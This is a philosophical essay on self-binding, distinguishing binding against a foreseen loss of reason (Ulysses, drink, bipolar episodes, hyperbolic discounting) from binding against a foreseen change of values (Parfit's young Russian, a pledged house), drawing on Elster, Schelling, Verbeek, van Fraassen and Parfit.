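# Binding a later self: foreseen loss of reason and foreseen change of values

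## Self-binding and the two reasons for it

Self-binding means acting now to remove an option from one's later choices, or to make it less attractive, because one expects to choose it later and does not want to. A man trying to drink less keeps no liquor in the house, and a shopper who fears a spree leaves her money at home. Philosophers and economists also call this precommitment, and the classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship passed the sirens. People bind themselves for two different reasons. Some expect to be unable to think rationally for a while because of drink, craving, panic or illness. Others expect to stay rational but come to care about different things. A restriction that makes sense for one of these reasons can be hard to defend for the other.

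### How fewer options can help

People usually want more options and earlier rewards. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster, starts from the odd fact that they sometimes want fewer options or later rewards.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021). At 1pm, someone at work would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to stay off it, and would least like to spend half an hour there. Once she logs on, she will want the half hour, but by 1:31 her original ranking will have returned. If she does what she most prefers at each moment, she logs on, stays on, and gets the outcome she ranks last both before and after. If she foresees this, she can stay off and settle for her second choice, or she can install an app at 12:59 that cuts her off after five minutes. Removing the half-hour option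 lets her get her first choice, less whatever the app costs her. If the app costs more than five minutes online are worth to her, she does better to stay off.

Elster defined self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, reduces the definition to two conditions. Let S be the set of options a person would face later if she did nothing now, and S′ the set she will face if she acts. The first condition is that S′ is a proper subset of S, so she keeps some of the old options, loses at least one and gains none. The second is that binding herself is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing later would be without it. The second condition explains why weak-willed people can bind themselves at all. For example, a smoker who could not refuse a cigarette at night may still manage not to buy a packet earlier in the day.

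Verbeek criticizes both conditions. He points out that the ease of an act of binding has no bearing on whether it closes off the option. That is true, though ease still affects whether the person will bring herself to do it. He also thinks the subset condition is too strict. An office worker who wants to get past a bar without going in might sign up for an evening lecture. This removes the bar from his options but adds the lecture, and surely he has bound himself. This second objection applies more to Verbeek's own restatement of the condition than to Elster's version. *Ulysses Rebound*, a philosophy dissertation (Rothwell 2025), quotes the 1979 wording, which requires only that the new set of options not include the whole of the old one. Signing up for the lecture meets that requirement because it removes the bar.

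The list that Rothwell quotes has three more conditions. The person must act in order to make the later choice more likely, so a smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home has not bound herself. She must do something, not just leave something undone. And her act must set off a causal process in the outside world. A resolution alone does not qualify, because someone who has broken resolutions before has good reason to expect to break the next one. A person can, however, bind herself by making an option less attractive without removing it. For example, a smoker who tells her friends that she has quit can still smoke, but she will face their sarcasm if she does.

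The condition about the outside world is hard to apply to a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher whom Rothwell discusses, objects that the friend is hardly a causal mechanism, since the outcome depends on what the friend decides at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Rothwell replies that the point of handing over the keys is to give up control. Both are partly right. Unlike a lock, a friend can take account of a sick child who needs driving to hospital, but a friend can also be swayed by a plausible excuse.

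### Reasons and devices

Elster (2000) says in *Preface and Acknowledgments* that the main idea of his later analysis is a distinction between reasons for precommitment and devices for it. The reason is what the person fears in her later choice, and the device is what she does about it. His reasons are passion, preference change and two varieties of time-inconsistency, in which a person can foresee that the plan that is best today will not be best when the time comes to carry it out. His devices include removing options, making them more costly, delaying them and avoiding learning that they exist. Some things, such as anger, can be either a reason or a device. People take precautions against their own anger, but they also commit themselves to anger in advance because it helps them get their way.

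The distinction matters because people can use the same device for very different reasons. Someone who locks a document away may fear that they will stop thinking clearly for an evening or that their values will change by middle age, and nobody can tell which from the lock alone.

People bind themselves when they want now to frustrate what they will want later. Many foreseen changes of preference don't call for this. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), a person can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night without any conflict between the two moods. Similarly, a traveller who knows that he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure that his hotel room has a television, because he treats his evening wishes as the ones that count for the evening. Another traveller, who expects to have the same wish, asks for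 a room without a television and would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

### One pledge, three changes of mind

Suppose a woman of thirty-five pledges to give a house she has inherited to a charity for homeless families in ten years. She signs the transfer, leaves the papers with a friend, and tells the friend to give them to the charity when the ten years are up, whatever she says in the meantime. In the ninth year, she asks the friend to return the papers.

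The friend must decide whether to follow the woman's judgment when she signed or her judgment now that she is at the door. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, raises the same question with his graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling asks whether someone who has promised to frustrate a person later must keep the promise, or even may keep it, once that person releases them from it. There is also the question of whether the woman will later agree that the friend was right to refuse, if the friend does refuse. The answers depend on why she has come.

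In the first case, she is drunk. After a family party where the old photographs came out, she cannot bear to let the house go. At thirty-five she knew she had evenings like this. This is a foreseen loss of reason, because she is judging badly by standards she still holds and will apply again in the morning. The earlier judgment should prevail, and most people would readily side with it. Schelling remarks that whatever obligation bystanders feel in such cases is usually to the sober self, to whom they will have to explain themselves the next day. She may release the friend, but not tonight, and by morning she will very probably be grateful for the refusal.

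However, gratitude is weaker evidence than it looks. Schelling describes a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down, against his clear and desperate pleas, while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab bears them no grudge later. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, but he began to doubt it because the Ahab who is glad to be alive is no longer facing the iron. Thanks from someone who has the benefit and is no longer suffering for it cannot show that the benefit was worth the suffering. This worry matters little in the case of the friend with the papers, because waiting a night is almost no burden to the woman.

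Now suppose she is sober, but over nine years she has come to believe that property ought to stay in a family. She had suspected this might happen when she watched it happen to her brothers. She remembers the pledge and understands it, but thinks it was a mistake she made when she was younger. This is a foreseen change of values, and it makes all three questions harder. The woman who signed and the woman at the door both judge correctly by their own values, and it isn't obvious which values to use.

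Verbeek has a case that seems to favour the woman at the door. Mark, aged eleven, finds girls repulsive, but he has noticed that slightly older boys do not, and he expects to change in the same way. Verbeek thinks Mark should not bind himself to a life without girls, since he has no reason to distrust his later judgment, and what is good for a boy of eleven is not always good for one of sixteen. But Mark's choice is mainly about Mark. The families who would live in the house need it just as much after its owner has grown fond of inherited wealth, so her change of heart does not alter what is at stake in the way that his does. On the other side, Pettigrew notes that many theorists of autonomy think a person loses some of it when someone removes an option she would have taken. The bond therefore reduces the autonomy of the woman of forty-four if autonomy belongs to the self at a given time,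 but if it belongs to the whole life, she may still count as having directed that life herself.

The dilemma is over who can release the friend from the promise. If the woman at the door can, the promise doesn't protect against the very thing it was meant to prevent. If only her judgment at thirty-five counts, nobody can ever release the friend, because she cannot be thirty-five again. Anglo-American law mostly avoids this dilemma by not enforcing such commitments. Schelling explains that a legally binding promise must be made to someone else, and that a person who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes. A weight-loss camp cannot hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she begged the staff beforehand to ignore such a request.

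Her later agreement would not settle much either. She will probably not agree that the friend was right, but she will be judging by the values the bond was meant to resist. Suppose instead that the friend gives the house away and she grows into the role of generous donor. An example from Pettigrew shows why her approval would not vindicate the friend. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man who does not want children into adopting one. He comes to love the child, and when he finds out what the government did he is sincerely glad of it, but the manipulation produced his approval.

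In the last version, she has learned that the charity is a fraud whose directors sell the houses and keep the money. She wants to shelter homeless families as much as ever. Her later judgment should prevail because it is her earlier judgment with a false belief removed. She may release the friend immediately. If the friend refused anyway, neither her later self nor the earlier self who signed would ever think the refusal was right. Verbeek also treats new information as a legitimate reason to reopen a decision, but adds that someone who is under pressure and likely to make a mistake may still do better to stick to the old plan.

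Learning is also harder to foresee than the other two changes. If she had expected at thirty-five to discover that this charity was a fraud, she would have distrusted it already and chosen another. She could foresee only that she might learn something, which is a reason to write an exception into the bond but not a reason to make the bond in the first place.

A rough way to tell the versions apart is to imagine explaining the visit to the woman at thirty-five. If she heard that she would be drunk and sentimental, she would say that this is no reason at all. If she heard about the fraud, she would take the papers back herself. If she heard that family property would come to matter more to her than strangers' housing, she would fully understand the reason and reject it.

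A change in someone's choices can be mistaken for a change in their values. Pettigrew mentions a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety, but who at both ages wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure. If the woman wants the house back because she has lost her job and has nowhere to live, her values may be the same as before. She did not mean to bind herself in that situation, and the friend should treat the request much as if she had learned something.

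### What the bond should cover, and when it should lapse

If she had known at thirty-five which of these changes to expect, she would have given the friend different instructions. "Not until the morning" is enough against drink, because the bond need cover only what she asks for while drunk and can lapse when she is sober. A delay stops an impulse that cannot outlast it. Schelling observes that the law's main guard against impetuous decisions works this way, by imposing delays and by rules such as issuing marriage licences only in the daytime.

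Delay does not protect against a change of values, because the person will still hold the new values when the delay ends. A bond made for this reason has to hold against calm, informed and repeated requests until the house has changed hands. That is a lot to impose on a competent adult, so it needs a stronger justification.

Either bond needs a way out in case she learns something that justifies release. She could name an event in advance, such as a fraud conviction, or let the friend decide what counts. Naming a conviction would miss frauds that no court has dealt with. If the friend decides, she could at forty-four present her new attachment to family property as something life has taught her, and the friend may have trouble saying why it isn't. Rothwell reports that Elster met the same difficulty in constitutions, where framers who add escape clauses to keep a constitution from becoming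 a suicide pact may find that it no longer prevents suicide.

### The cases

Ulysses is the standard example of a foreseen loss of reason, and the philosopher Derek Parfit's young Russian, who expects to lose his ideals, is the standard example of a foreseen change of values. Doctors and legislators face the problem when a contented patient with dementia has an old directive refusing treatment or asking for death. Dutch and Quebec law both regulate such directives. The AI developer Anthropic pledged in 2023 to stop training or deploying stronger models if the required safeguards were not ready, and dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up bodies to control whoever runs them later, who may not be the people who made the rules. Elster came to think that this is usual in politics, where people mostly try to bind others, and he notes that Ulysses also put wax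 in his rowers' ears.

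## Ulysses and the sirens: binding against a foreseen loss of reason

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, on the night before Ulysses sails from her island, the goddess Circe tells him what dangers he will face, beginning with the sirens. In the translation on Perseids, an online platform for classical texts, she warns that they sit in a meadow beside a great heap of dead men's bones, and that anyone who comes near unknowingly and hears them never gets home to his wife and children. She tells Ulysses to stop his crew's ears with wax and have them row past. If he wants to hear the song himself, they should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and add more ropes if he begs them to untie him.

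Ulysses repeats the warning to the whole crew because he thinks it wrong for only one or two people to know it. Circe left it up to him whether to listen, but he tells the men that she ordered him, and only him, to do so. When the wind drops near the island, the men start rowing. Ulysses cuts up a cake of wax, kneads it soft and seals their ears with it, and they then tie him to the mast.

The sirens call to Ulysses by name and sing that they know everything the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth. They claim that every man who has heard them has gone on his way wiser. The Dickinson College Commentaries point out that bards elsewhere in the poem supply the same kind of knowledge. Ulysses longs to hear more and signals with his eyebrows for the crew to untie him. They row on, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, add ropes and pull them tighter. Once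 the ship is out of earshot, the men take the wax out of their ears and untie him.

He could have put wax in his own ears too. He chose ropes because he wanted to hear the song and live.

### Why the crew should keep rowing

Pelc asks which Ulysses to trust, and the answer can't rest only on which order came first. If a man already under the spell had told the crew to turn back in the morning and ignore whatever he said by then, they should not turn back, even though that order came first.

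The earlier Ulysses deserves the crew's trust because he is the better judge of whether to land. He has been told about the bones of the sirens' victims but has not yet heard the song. He wants to get home, and nothing in the story suggests that this changes at the mast. The song seems to change his view of what would happen if he landed. Circe says that men who listen unprepared never get home, while the sirens sing that their listeners sail away wiser. If he now believes the sirens, he is making a factual mistake by his own standards.

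The crew also learn nothing about the meadow from Ulysses's begging. Circe said that the song beguiles everyone, so he would beg whether the meadow was safe or deadly. A warning that the ship was leaking would be useful, but the crew have wax in their ears and see only his eyebrows moving, so they couldn't tell the warning from begging. Schelling imagines a law that would enforce contracts like this one, and he wants someone to check what the person is screaming about before everyone else ignores it.

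If the crew wrongly refuse to release Ulysses, he misses more of the song, but if they wrongly release him, he dies and they may well die with him. The danger to the crew makes this an easier case than most, since they would have good reason to keep rowing even if he had never given the order.

In many of Schelling's everyday cases, the person mainly puts himself at risk. A man leaves his alarm clock across the room because he knows he will turn it off if he can reach it. A parent ties a child's loose tooth to a doorknob and slams the door, because the child who wants the tooth out now will not want it out a second later. Someone walking in the winter woods finds a stranger freezing to death. The stranger feels drowsy and no longer cold, and asks to be left alone. Getting him on his feet may be impossible, but Schelling thinks it is easy to decide not to obey him.

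He explains these cases by comparing a person's preferences to a map. The man in bed and the man in the snow are their usual selves, except that part of the map is dark and they cannot picture the bad consequences of staying put. People who are elated or furious can see the whole map, but some places are so brightly lit that they can't judge the rest. None of these people has come to care about new things.

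The ropes also worked where a promise might have failed. Later in the same book, Ulysses makes his men swear not to kill the sun god's cattle. They keep their oath while the food lasts, but the wind traps them on the island for a month and they begin to starve. Eurylochus, who had helped to tighten the ropes, argues that he would rather drown quickly than waste away, and the men kill the cattle. They needed something stronger than an oath, though it is less clear that they had lost their reason, since Eurylochus compared two ways of dying and picked one.

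### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

People can foresee a lapse of this kind even when no drink, panic or magic is involved. One explanation starts from discounting, giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with the main insight. Strotz suggested in 1956 that people discount in a way that makes their preferences change predictably over time, so they have to plan around their own later choices.

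Standard economic theory assumes that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. Suppose someone discounts by 10% a day and can have 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 13. On day 10, the 100 is worth 100 × 0.9³, or about 73, so she prefers to wait. She has the same preference on any earlier day, because the extra delay reduces the value of both rewards by the same factor. Strotz noted that any other pattern of discounting makes preferences inconsistent over time, though he did not say which pattern people follow.

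Ainslie proposed a hyperbola, in which value = amount / (1 + k × delay) and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, value = amount / (1 + delay in days). Under this formula, the same two rewards look very different as they get closer.

| Seen from | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 13 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 | 100 |
| Day 6 | 60/5 = 12 | 100/8 = 12.5 | 100 |
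| Day 7 | 60/4 = 15 | 100/7 = 14.3 | 60 |
| Day 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/4 = 25 | 60 |

Her preference reverses halfway between day 6 and day 7, although she has learned nothing new about either reward. Before then, she has to give up the option of taking the 60 if she wants the 100. On day 0, giving it up is worth about 1.7 to her, the difference between the two rewards' values that day.

This can be called a loss of reason even though the same formula produces both rankings and she is discounting on day 0 too. Suppose that on day 10, just as she reaches for the 60, someone offers her a second choice between 60 on day 30 and 100 on day 33. She values these at 2.9 and 4.2, so she would rather wait for the 100. She still thinks an extra 40 is worth a three-day wait, and she makes an exception only for the reward in front of her. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes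 the same pattern in someone who would rather spend a little spare money today than save it for retirement, but who wants to save when the next paycheck comes. Someone who makes the same exception every payday never saves anything.

Many economists prefer a different model, in which people discount future rewards at a steady rate until an appetite or emotion makes an immediate reward much more attractive. This seems closer to the sirens' effect on Ulysses. Ainslie agrees that arousal explains some lapses but argues that it cannot explain all of them, because a reward can tempt people just by being close.

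His account also suggests a way of resisting temptation without external restraints. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first but then flattens out, so a long series of distant rewards can add up. In Ainslie's example, a person expects four rewards of 10, spaced ten time units apart, and values the first at 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, she values the whole series at 2.15. If she discounted exponentially, and steeply enough to value the first reward at 1, she would value the series at only 1.11. Someone who treats tonight's drink as settling what she will do on many other nights therefore has more to lose by giving in. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students who chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones. Far more of them waited when they made five choices at once than when they made them separately, and the same happened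 with slices of pizza. Ainslie and a colleague found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, which makes it unlikely that the students were only following a cultural ideal of patience.

### Would I treat my later opinion as evidence?

Discounting is about what people want, but philosophers have also asked how someone's current beliefs should relate to the beliefs she expects to have later. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a principle called Reflection, which requires her present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. He gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces at 6pm that the chance of rain is 50%, even though his own methods guarantee that his 8am forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. The forecaster should already have taken this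 into account.

For exact probabilities, the principle is

P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x.

Here P is the person's probability now and pₜ is her probability at a later time t. If she supposes that she will later give A a probability of x, she should give it a probability of x now, on that supposition. Her present probability should therefore be the average of the ones she may have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, if a woman waiting for a scan thinks it equally likely that she will end the week 90% sure or 10% sure of a fracture, she should be 50% sure now. Briggs writes in *Distorted Reflection* that agents should treat their future selves as experts.

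This is good advice for the woman waiting for the scan, but it fails when a drug will produce the later opinion. Patrick Maher, one of van Fraassen's critics, imagines a man who is sure that he will be overconfident after ten drinks. Suppose that before the party he thinks he would have a 30% chance of driving home safely after ten drinks, but is certain that he will then put the chance at 95%. Under Reflection, he should put it at 95% now, and he would then see little reason to give anyone his keys. David Christensen, whose example is a psychedelic drink, says that it would sometimes be "downright stupid" to satisfy the principle.

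Ulysses appears to be in the same position. On van Fraassen's reading, he believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects to believe during the song that it would bring peace and happiness. Van Fraassen admits that readers have to supply these beliefs themselves, since Homer tells the episode as if Ulysses had no inner life.

Van Fraassen keeps the principle by arguing that such cases do not violate it. When someone repeats what a hypnotist has planted, the words do not express his own opinion, and van Fraassen thinks that severe enough effects of drink or sirens can be treated the same way. For the principle's purposes, the person will have no opinion at that time, just as if he were dead. When people will still be in control, van Fraassen thinks they should commit themselves to changing their minds only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers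 that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks she should say that, since she has been warned, she will take care, rather than predict her conversion as she might predict that her hair will turn grey.

That may be good advice for a scientist, but it is dangerous for a drinker, because people who are confident that they will take care tend to keep their car keys. Richard Jeffrey suggested a simpler repair, applying the principle only to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly describes van Fraassen's original version as about learning, or favourable changes in general. These philosophers disagree about how to state the principle, but none thinks the drinker should become more confident now because he will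 be more confident later.

Someone deciding whether to bind herself can therefore ask whether she would treat her later opinion as evidence, and so change her mind if she learned it today. The woman waiting for the scan should, so she has no reason to bind herself against the change, but the drinker should not, because ten drinks would make him confident that he could drive whether or not he could.

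This question is harder to use when the person's values will change. Van Fraassen describes a boy called Pierino who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. A trader gives him one block for three marbles now and sells them back for nine blocks a year later. Pierino thinks each trade is fair when he makes it, yet he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. He is worse off by both sets of values, so he has reason to avoid making both trades. But this does not show that either set is wrong, and his later love of marbles is not obviously evidence that he has overlooked anything.

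### What people with bipolar disorder say

Many people with bipolar disorder have been through several episodes of mania or depression and can compare how they thought then with how they think when they are well. Some would like to write a self-binding directive, which tells clinicians to overrule them if they refuse treatment during a future severe episode. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (*The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues examined why people with the condition support or oppose these directives.

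In October 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis completed it. One question described a statement asking others to respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. On a five-point scale, 77% of respondents rated this as definitely or probably a good idea, and 10% thought it was not. The researchers analysed 565 usable explanations of these ratings, of which 463 (82%) came from people who endorsed self-binding, 37 from people who were ambivalent and 65 from people who rejected it.

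Of the 463 who endorsed it, 411 (89%) cited distorted thinking when ill. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment, and 36 mentioned broader ones such as having more control. One respondent described becoming suicidal during episodes, convinced each time that they truly wanted to die, and feeling extraordinarily grateful afterwards to be alive. These people know roughly what they will think when they are ill, and they do not treat those thoughts as evidence.

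The survey may overstate support for self-binding among people with bipolar disorder. The response rate was only 5.6%, counting carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Supporters were also about twice as likely as ambivalent respondents to give usable reasons, which largely explains why support was higher among the written answers than in the whole sample. Still, many respondents knew from experience what self-binding could involve. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been admitted to hospital, and 36% of the supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of those who rejected the idea. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, also found that people who had experienced compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding.

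### A bar called the Sirens

Verbeek retells the story of Ulysses with a more ordinary temptation. After a long day at the office in Troy, Ulysses is heading home to the suburb of Ithaca, where Penelope has dinner waiting. He is about to pass his favourite bar, the Sirens, and can hear his friends inside. He would rather go home tonight, but he knows that if he gets any closer they will call him over, and that if he goes in he will stay too long, so he decides to go home and does.

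Verbeek asks what made this rational and considers three versions of the story. In the first, Ulysses still prefers to go home when he reaches the bar, so he did not need to decide anything in advance. In the second, he thinks going home is better but gives in anyway. Verbeek treats that as a lapse of reason and doubts that a decision alone would get Ulysses past the bar. In the third, Ulysses is still fully rational at the door but has come to prefer a few hours with his friends to dinner and a good night's sleep.

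Elster advises treating this last case just like weakness of will, so Ulysses should take a different route home. He could also leave a large sum of money with a friend, who gets to keep it if Ulysses enters the bar. Verbeek traces this advice to Elster's view that to prefer something is simply to choose it when given the choice. If that is right, nobody can choose against his own preference. Once Ulysses prefers the bar, he will rationally go in unless something has changed his options, so he has to change them beforehand if he wants to stay out.

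Verbeek thinks this misses the importance of the decision itself. If someone asked Ulysses why he walked past, he could reply that he had decided to go home, and that seems to be a real reason. Verbeek draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which people make plans because they have limited time and make mistakes under pressure. A plan can only help with this if they don't reconsider it whenever they feel like doing something else. On this view, Ulysses can keep to his decision and walk past a door even when it is open. Andreou similarly suggests that if rational people can stick to their resolutions, it may be needlessly roundabout for them to give something up to remove their other options.

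But Ulysses will prefer the bar when he carries out his plan, so it isn't obvious why the plan should follow his earlier preference. Verbeek replies that Ulysses has already taken his later preference into account. He gives it some weight, but not all, because he doubts that it will reflect the real value of the two evenings as well as his present preference does. He might be wrong, and a night at the bar might be better for him. But he is more likely to make a mistake at the door, with his friends calling and no time to think, than he is now.

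This is a good reason to go home, but it changes the case. Verbeek started with a Ulysses who would lose none of his rational powers, but his answer depends on Ulysses judging less well at the door. Judging less well is a much milder problem than being drunk or bewitched, but it is of the same kind. If Ulysses came to value his friends more over several years, after plenty of calm thought, Verbeek's argument would not give him a reason to follow his old preference.

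Mark, the eleven-year-old who expects to like girls one day, is closer to that. He foresees his change at least as clearly as Ulysses foresees his, but he does not expect to judge badly afterwards. According to Verbeek, people who expect to judge well later need no commitment. Those who expect their judgment to be clouded should decide now and stick to the decision. If they expect to be unable to stick to it, they should change their situation so that they don't have to.

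Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek discusses, explains why an earlier decision should count by comparing it to an order from someone with authority. Drivers have reason to obey a traffic warden who waves them to the right because this coordinates them with everyone else. Patients have reason to obey a doctor because the doctor is better placed to judge what will help. Den Hartogh thinks an earlier decision has only the doctor's kind of authority. A patient can take antibiotics without working through the medical evidence herself, but she should not obey a doctor who prescribes huge quantities of cocaine for a cold. Similarly, Ulysses should follow his earlier decision as long as he was better placed to judge when he made it. He no longer has this reason if he learns something important, or if he reaches the bar with a clear head and plenty of time.

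Verbeek agrees about Ulysses but thinks some decisions have more authority than this. He imagines a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails. It would now be unfair to give the treat to Peter, even though she was no better placed to judge between the children when she chose the rule than she is now. So a decision can create a new reason, at least when other people have a claim to fair treatment. But when a choice affects only the person making it, and she expects to judge as well later as she does now, her earlier decision has no authority over her later one on den Hartogh's account.

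### Who decides what counts as bad judgment

The earlier self usually decides that the later one will judge badly, so she can attribute any change of mind she dislikes to a loss of reason. Van Fraassen explicitly lets the person herself say which foreseen changes are pathological. Mark, in Verbeek's example, could easily abuse this. He sees slightly older boys lose their cool and go "completely gaga", which sounds much like what the sirens do to sailors. Adults know that Mark would be wrong to bind himself, but they know this from having been through the change, and he hasn't. A devout young man could likewise decide that anyone who loses faith must be ill, and bind himself against losing his own.

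Schelling notices a similar bias in himself. He thinks the person who sets the alarm clock does appreciate how unpleasant getting up will be. But he adds that he only writes when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed has nobody to speak for it. The bipolar survey has much the same limitation, since people in a severe episode are presumably less likely to fill in a questionnaire. Schelling also worries that if the law enforced vows, the wrong self might act first. For example, Mr Hyde could make Dr Jekyll promise to keep some of the potion in the house.

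According to Schelling, Elster proposed a way to tell which self is authentic. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present. Elster would side with the planner. This gives the right answer for Ulysses, who prepares carefully for the sirens and does nothing during the song to prepare for afterwards. But people can also plan carefully for bad ends. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia who learned to control their food intake by vomiting and can no longer stop, and few people would side with the self who worked out that method.

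Schelling doubts that there is always a single authentic self. He describes a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved at midday that nobody took the request seriously. The patient may be overreacting at night to a gloom that will lift by morning, or may forget during the day how terrible the nights are. He concludes that both selves can be authentic. Whoever looks after the patient then has to be fair to two selves with opposite needs, rather than try to decide which is real.

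Most cases are easier than this because there is something to check besides the earlier self's opinion. If a man is as sure of his driving on nights when he hits the gatepost as on nights when he drives well, his confidence is no evidence that he is driving well, and he can recognise this whatever he thinks of alcohol. The woman who takes the 60 on day 10 can notice that she still prefers to wait in every similar choice that is further away. People with bipolar disorder can look back at what they did in previous episodes and ask others who were there.

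These checks do not settle every objection to self-binding. In the survey by Gergel and colleagues, 26 of the 65 respondents who rejected it said that their thinking when unwell could be valid. One person wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Evidence of distorted thinking does not refute that claim, because the right to make bad decisions does not depend on good judgment. Supporters can reply that a directive is also the person's own decision, and that ignoring it would overrule the person too.

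Another respondent did not want treatment for mania at all. They enjoyed it, and said it made them happy and productive and let them move their life on in ways that were impossible in hospital. They did not feel the same about severe depression, when their behaviour was by far the most destructive, but they expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both. Perhaps they underestimate the harm they do when manic, and their friends and family might be able to tell them. But if they are right about the consequences and value them differently from the psychiatrist, their past episodes cannot show that refusing treatment would be a mistake.

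## The young Russian who expects to lose his ideals

The young Russian first appeared in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), and Parfit retold his story with small changes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Russian lives in the nineteenth century and will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

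He also tells her that he regards his ideals as essential to him. If he loses them, he says, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." She is then to regard her husband as only a later self of the man now speaking, and in the 1984 version as a "corrupted" one. She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

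Parfit argues that the wife could sensibly think the promise still binds her, and he works out what she would have to believe about her husband to think so. He does not argue that she has to refuse him.

### Who can release her?

Someone who receives a promise can normally cancel it. If a woman promises her neighbour a lift to the station, he can release her by telling her not to bother. Parfit thinks most people believe this about every promise, whatever its terms, as long as the recipient is of sound mind. In the later version he compares promises to orders. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary, but then orders them to retreat, they should retreat despite the wording of the first order.

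Sometimes a person who has been made a promise cannot release the other person from it. Parfit imagines asking a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. When he begs, she may well refuse, and she can do so while regarding him as the same man, with his judgment clouded by addiction. Parfit says the same about people under extreme stress or in great pain, and about Ulysses at the mast.

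The Russian's judgment is unimpaired. Parfit stipulates that the wife does not take her husband's change of mind as a sign that he can no longer think properly, and that she shares the usual view that the recipient of a promise can always cancel it when he is of sound mind. She can therefore believe that she still has to keep her promise only if she thinks this man is in some sense not its recipient. She made it to the young man, who is gone. Nobody else can release her, and the young man would cease to exist in trying to do so. Her position is like that of someone who promised a dying friend to help his children.

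The argument relies heavily on the comparison with the general, which is open to doubt. Troops should follow their general's latest order because he gives orders in response to what is happening on the battlefield, whereas the Russian wants a promise that holds whatever happens to him. Someone could therefore say that such promises are an exception, and that the wife may refuse his request simply because it is the one she promised to refuse. Nobody could then ever release her, as with the pledged house, but that is also true on Parfit's account.

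### What makes someone a later self

Parfit's way of talking depends on his view of what it takes for a person to go on existing. He thinks this consists only in more particular facts about the person's body and mind. He compares a person to a nation. Once a historian has described how far the English people and their political system continued after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing left to find out about whether the nation survived.

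The facts that matter most to him are psychological. A man has a direct connection with his past when he remembers an experience he had, carries out an intention he formed, or still has a belief, desire or character trait he had then. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections and comes in degrees. Psychological continuity needs only overlapping chains of them. A man of forty-five may remember almost nothing of a particular week when he was twenty-five and share few of the aims he had then. But on every day in between he remembered a good deal of the day before, so he is psychologically continuous with his younger self.

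On the psychological account Parfit sets out, continuity makes someone the same person over time, provided it has the right kind of cause and nobody else is continuous with him in the same way. By this standard, the middle-aged husband is the same person as the young man. Calling him a later self only means that the connections between them have become weak. Parfit warns in a note that people who talk this way are not reporting "the discovery of a new type of thing", and that asking when a self ended is like asking what marked the end of medieval England.

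The wife therefore only has to believe that her husband's relation to the young man is too weak to give him the young man's power to release her from her promise. She does not have to believe that her husband has died and that a stranger is living in the house. Another note to the 1973 paper makes her attitude easier to understand. In middle age she might ask herself whether she loves her husband and find the question baffling. She might then realise that she loves her husband as he used to be, the same young man she is loyal to.

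Parfit says that his view of persons makes such beliefs more plausible but does not entail them. Someone could accept everything he says about connectedness and still think that later selves inherit the rights and duties of earlier ones, as some people may think that children inherit their parents' commitments. To get from connectedness to the promise, he also assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible that it matters less. Most people already reason this way about family, and think they owe less to a distant cousin than to a sister.

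Parfit applies the same assumption to punishment. A man of ninety, who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize, confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit suggests that he may no longer deserve to be punished, and many people would probably agree. But it is easier to let an old man off than to take something away from him, and the Russian's wife is refusing him a power that he would ordinarily have.

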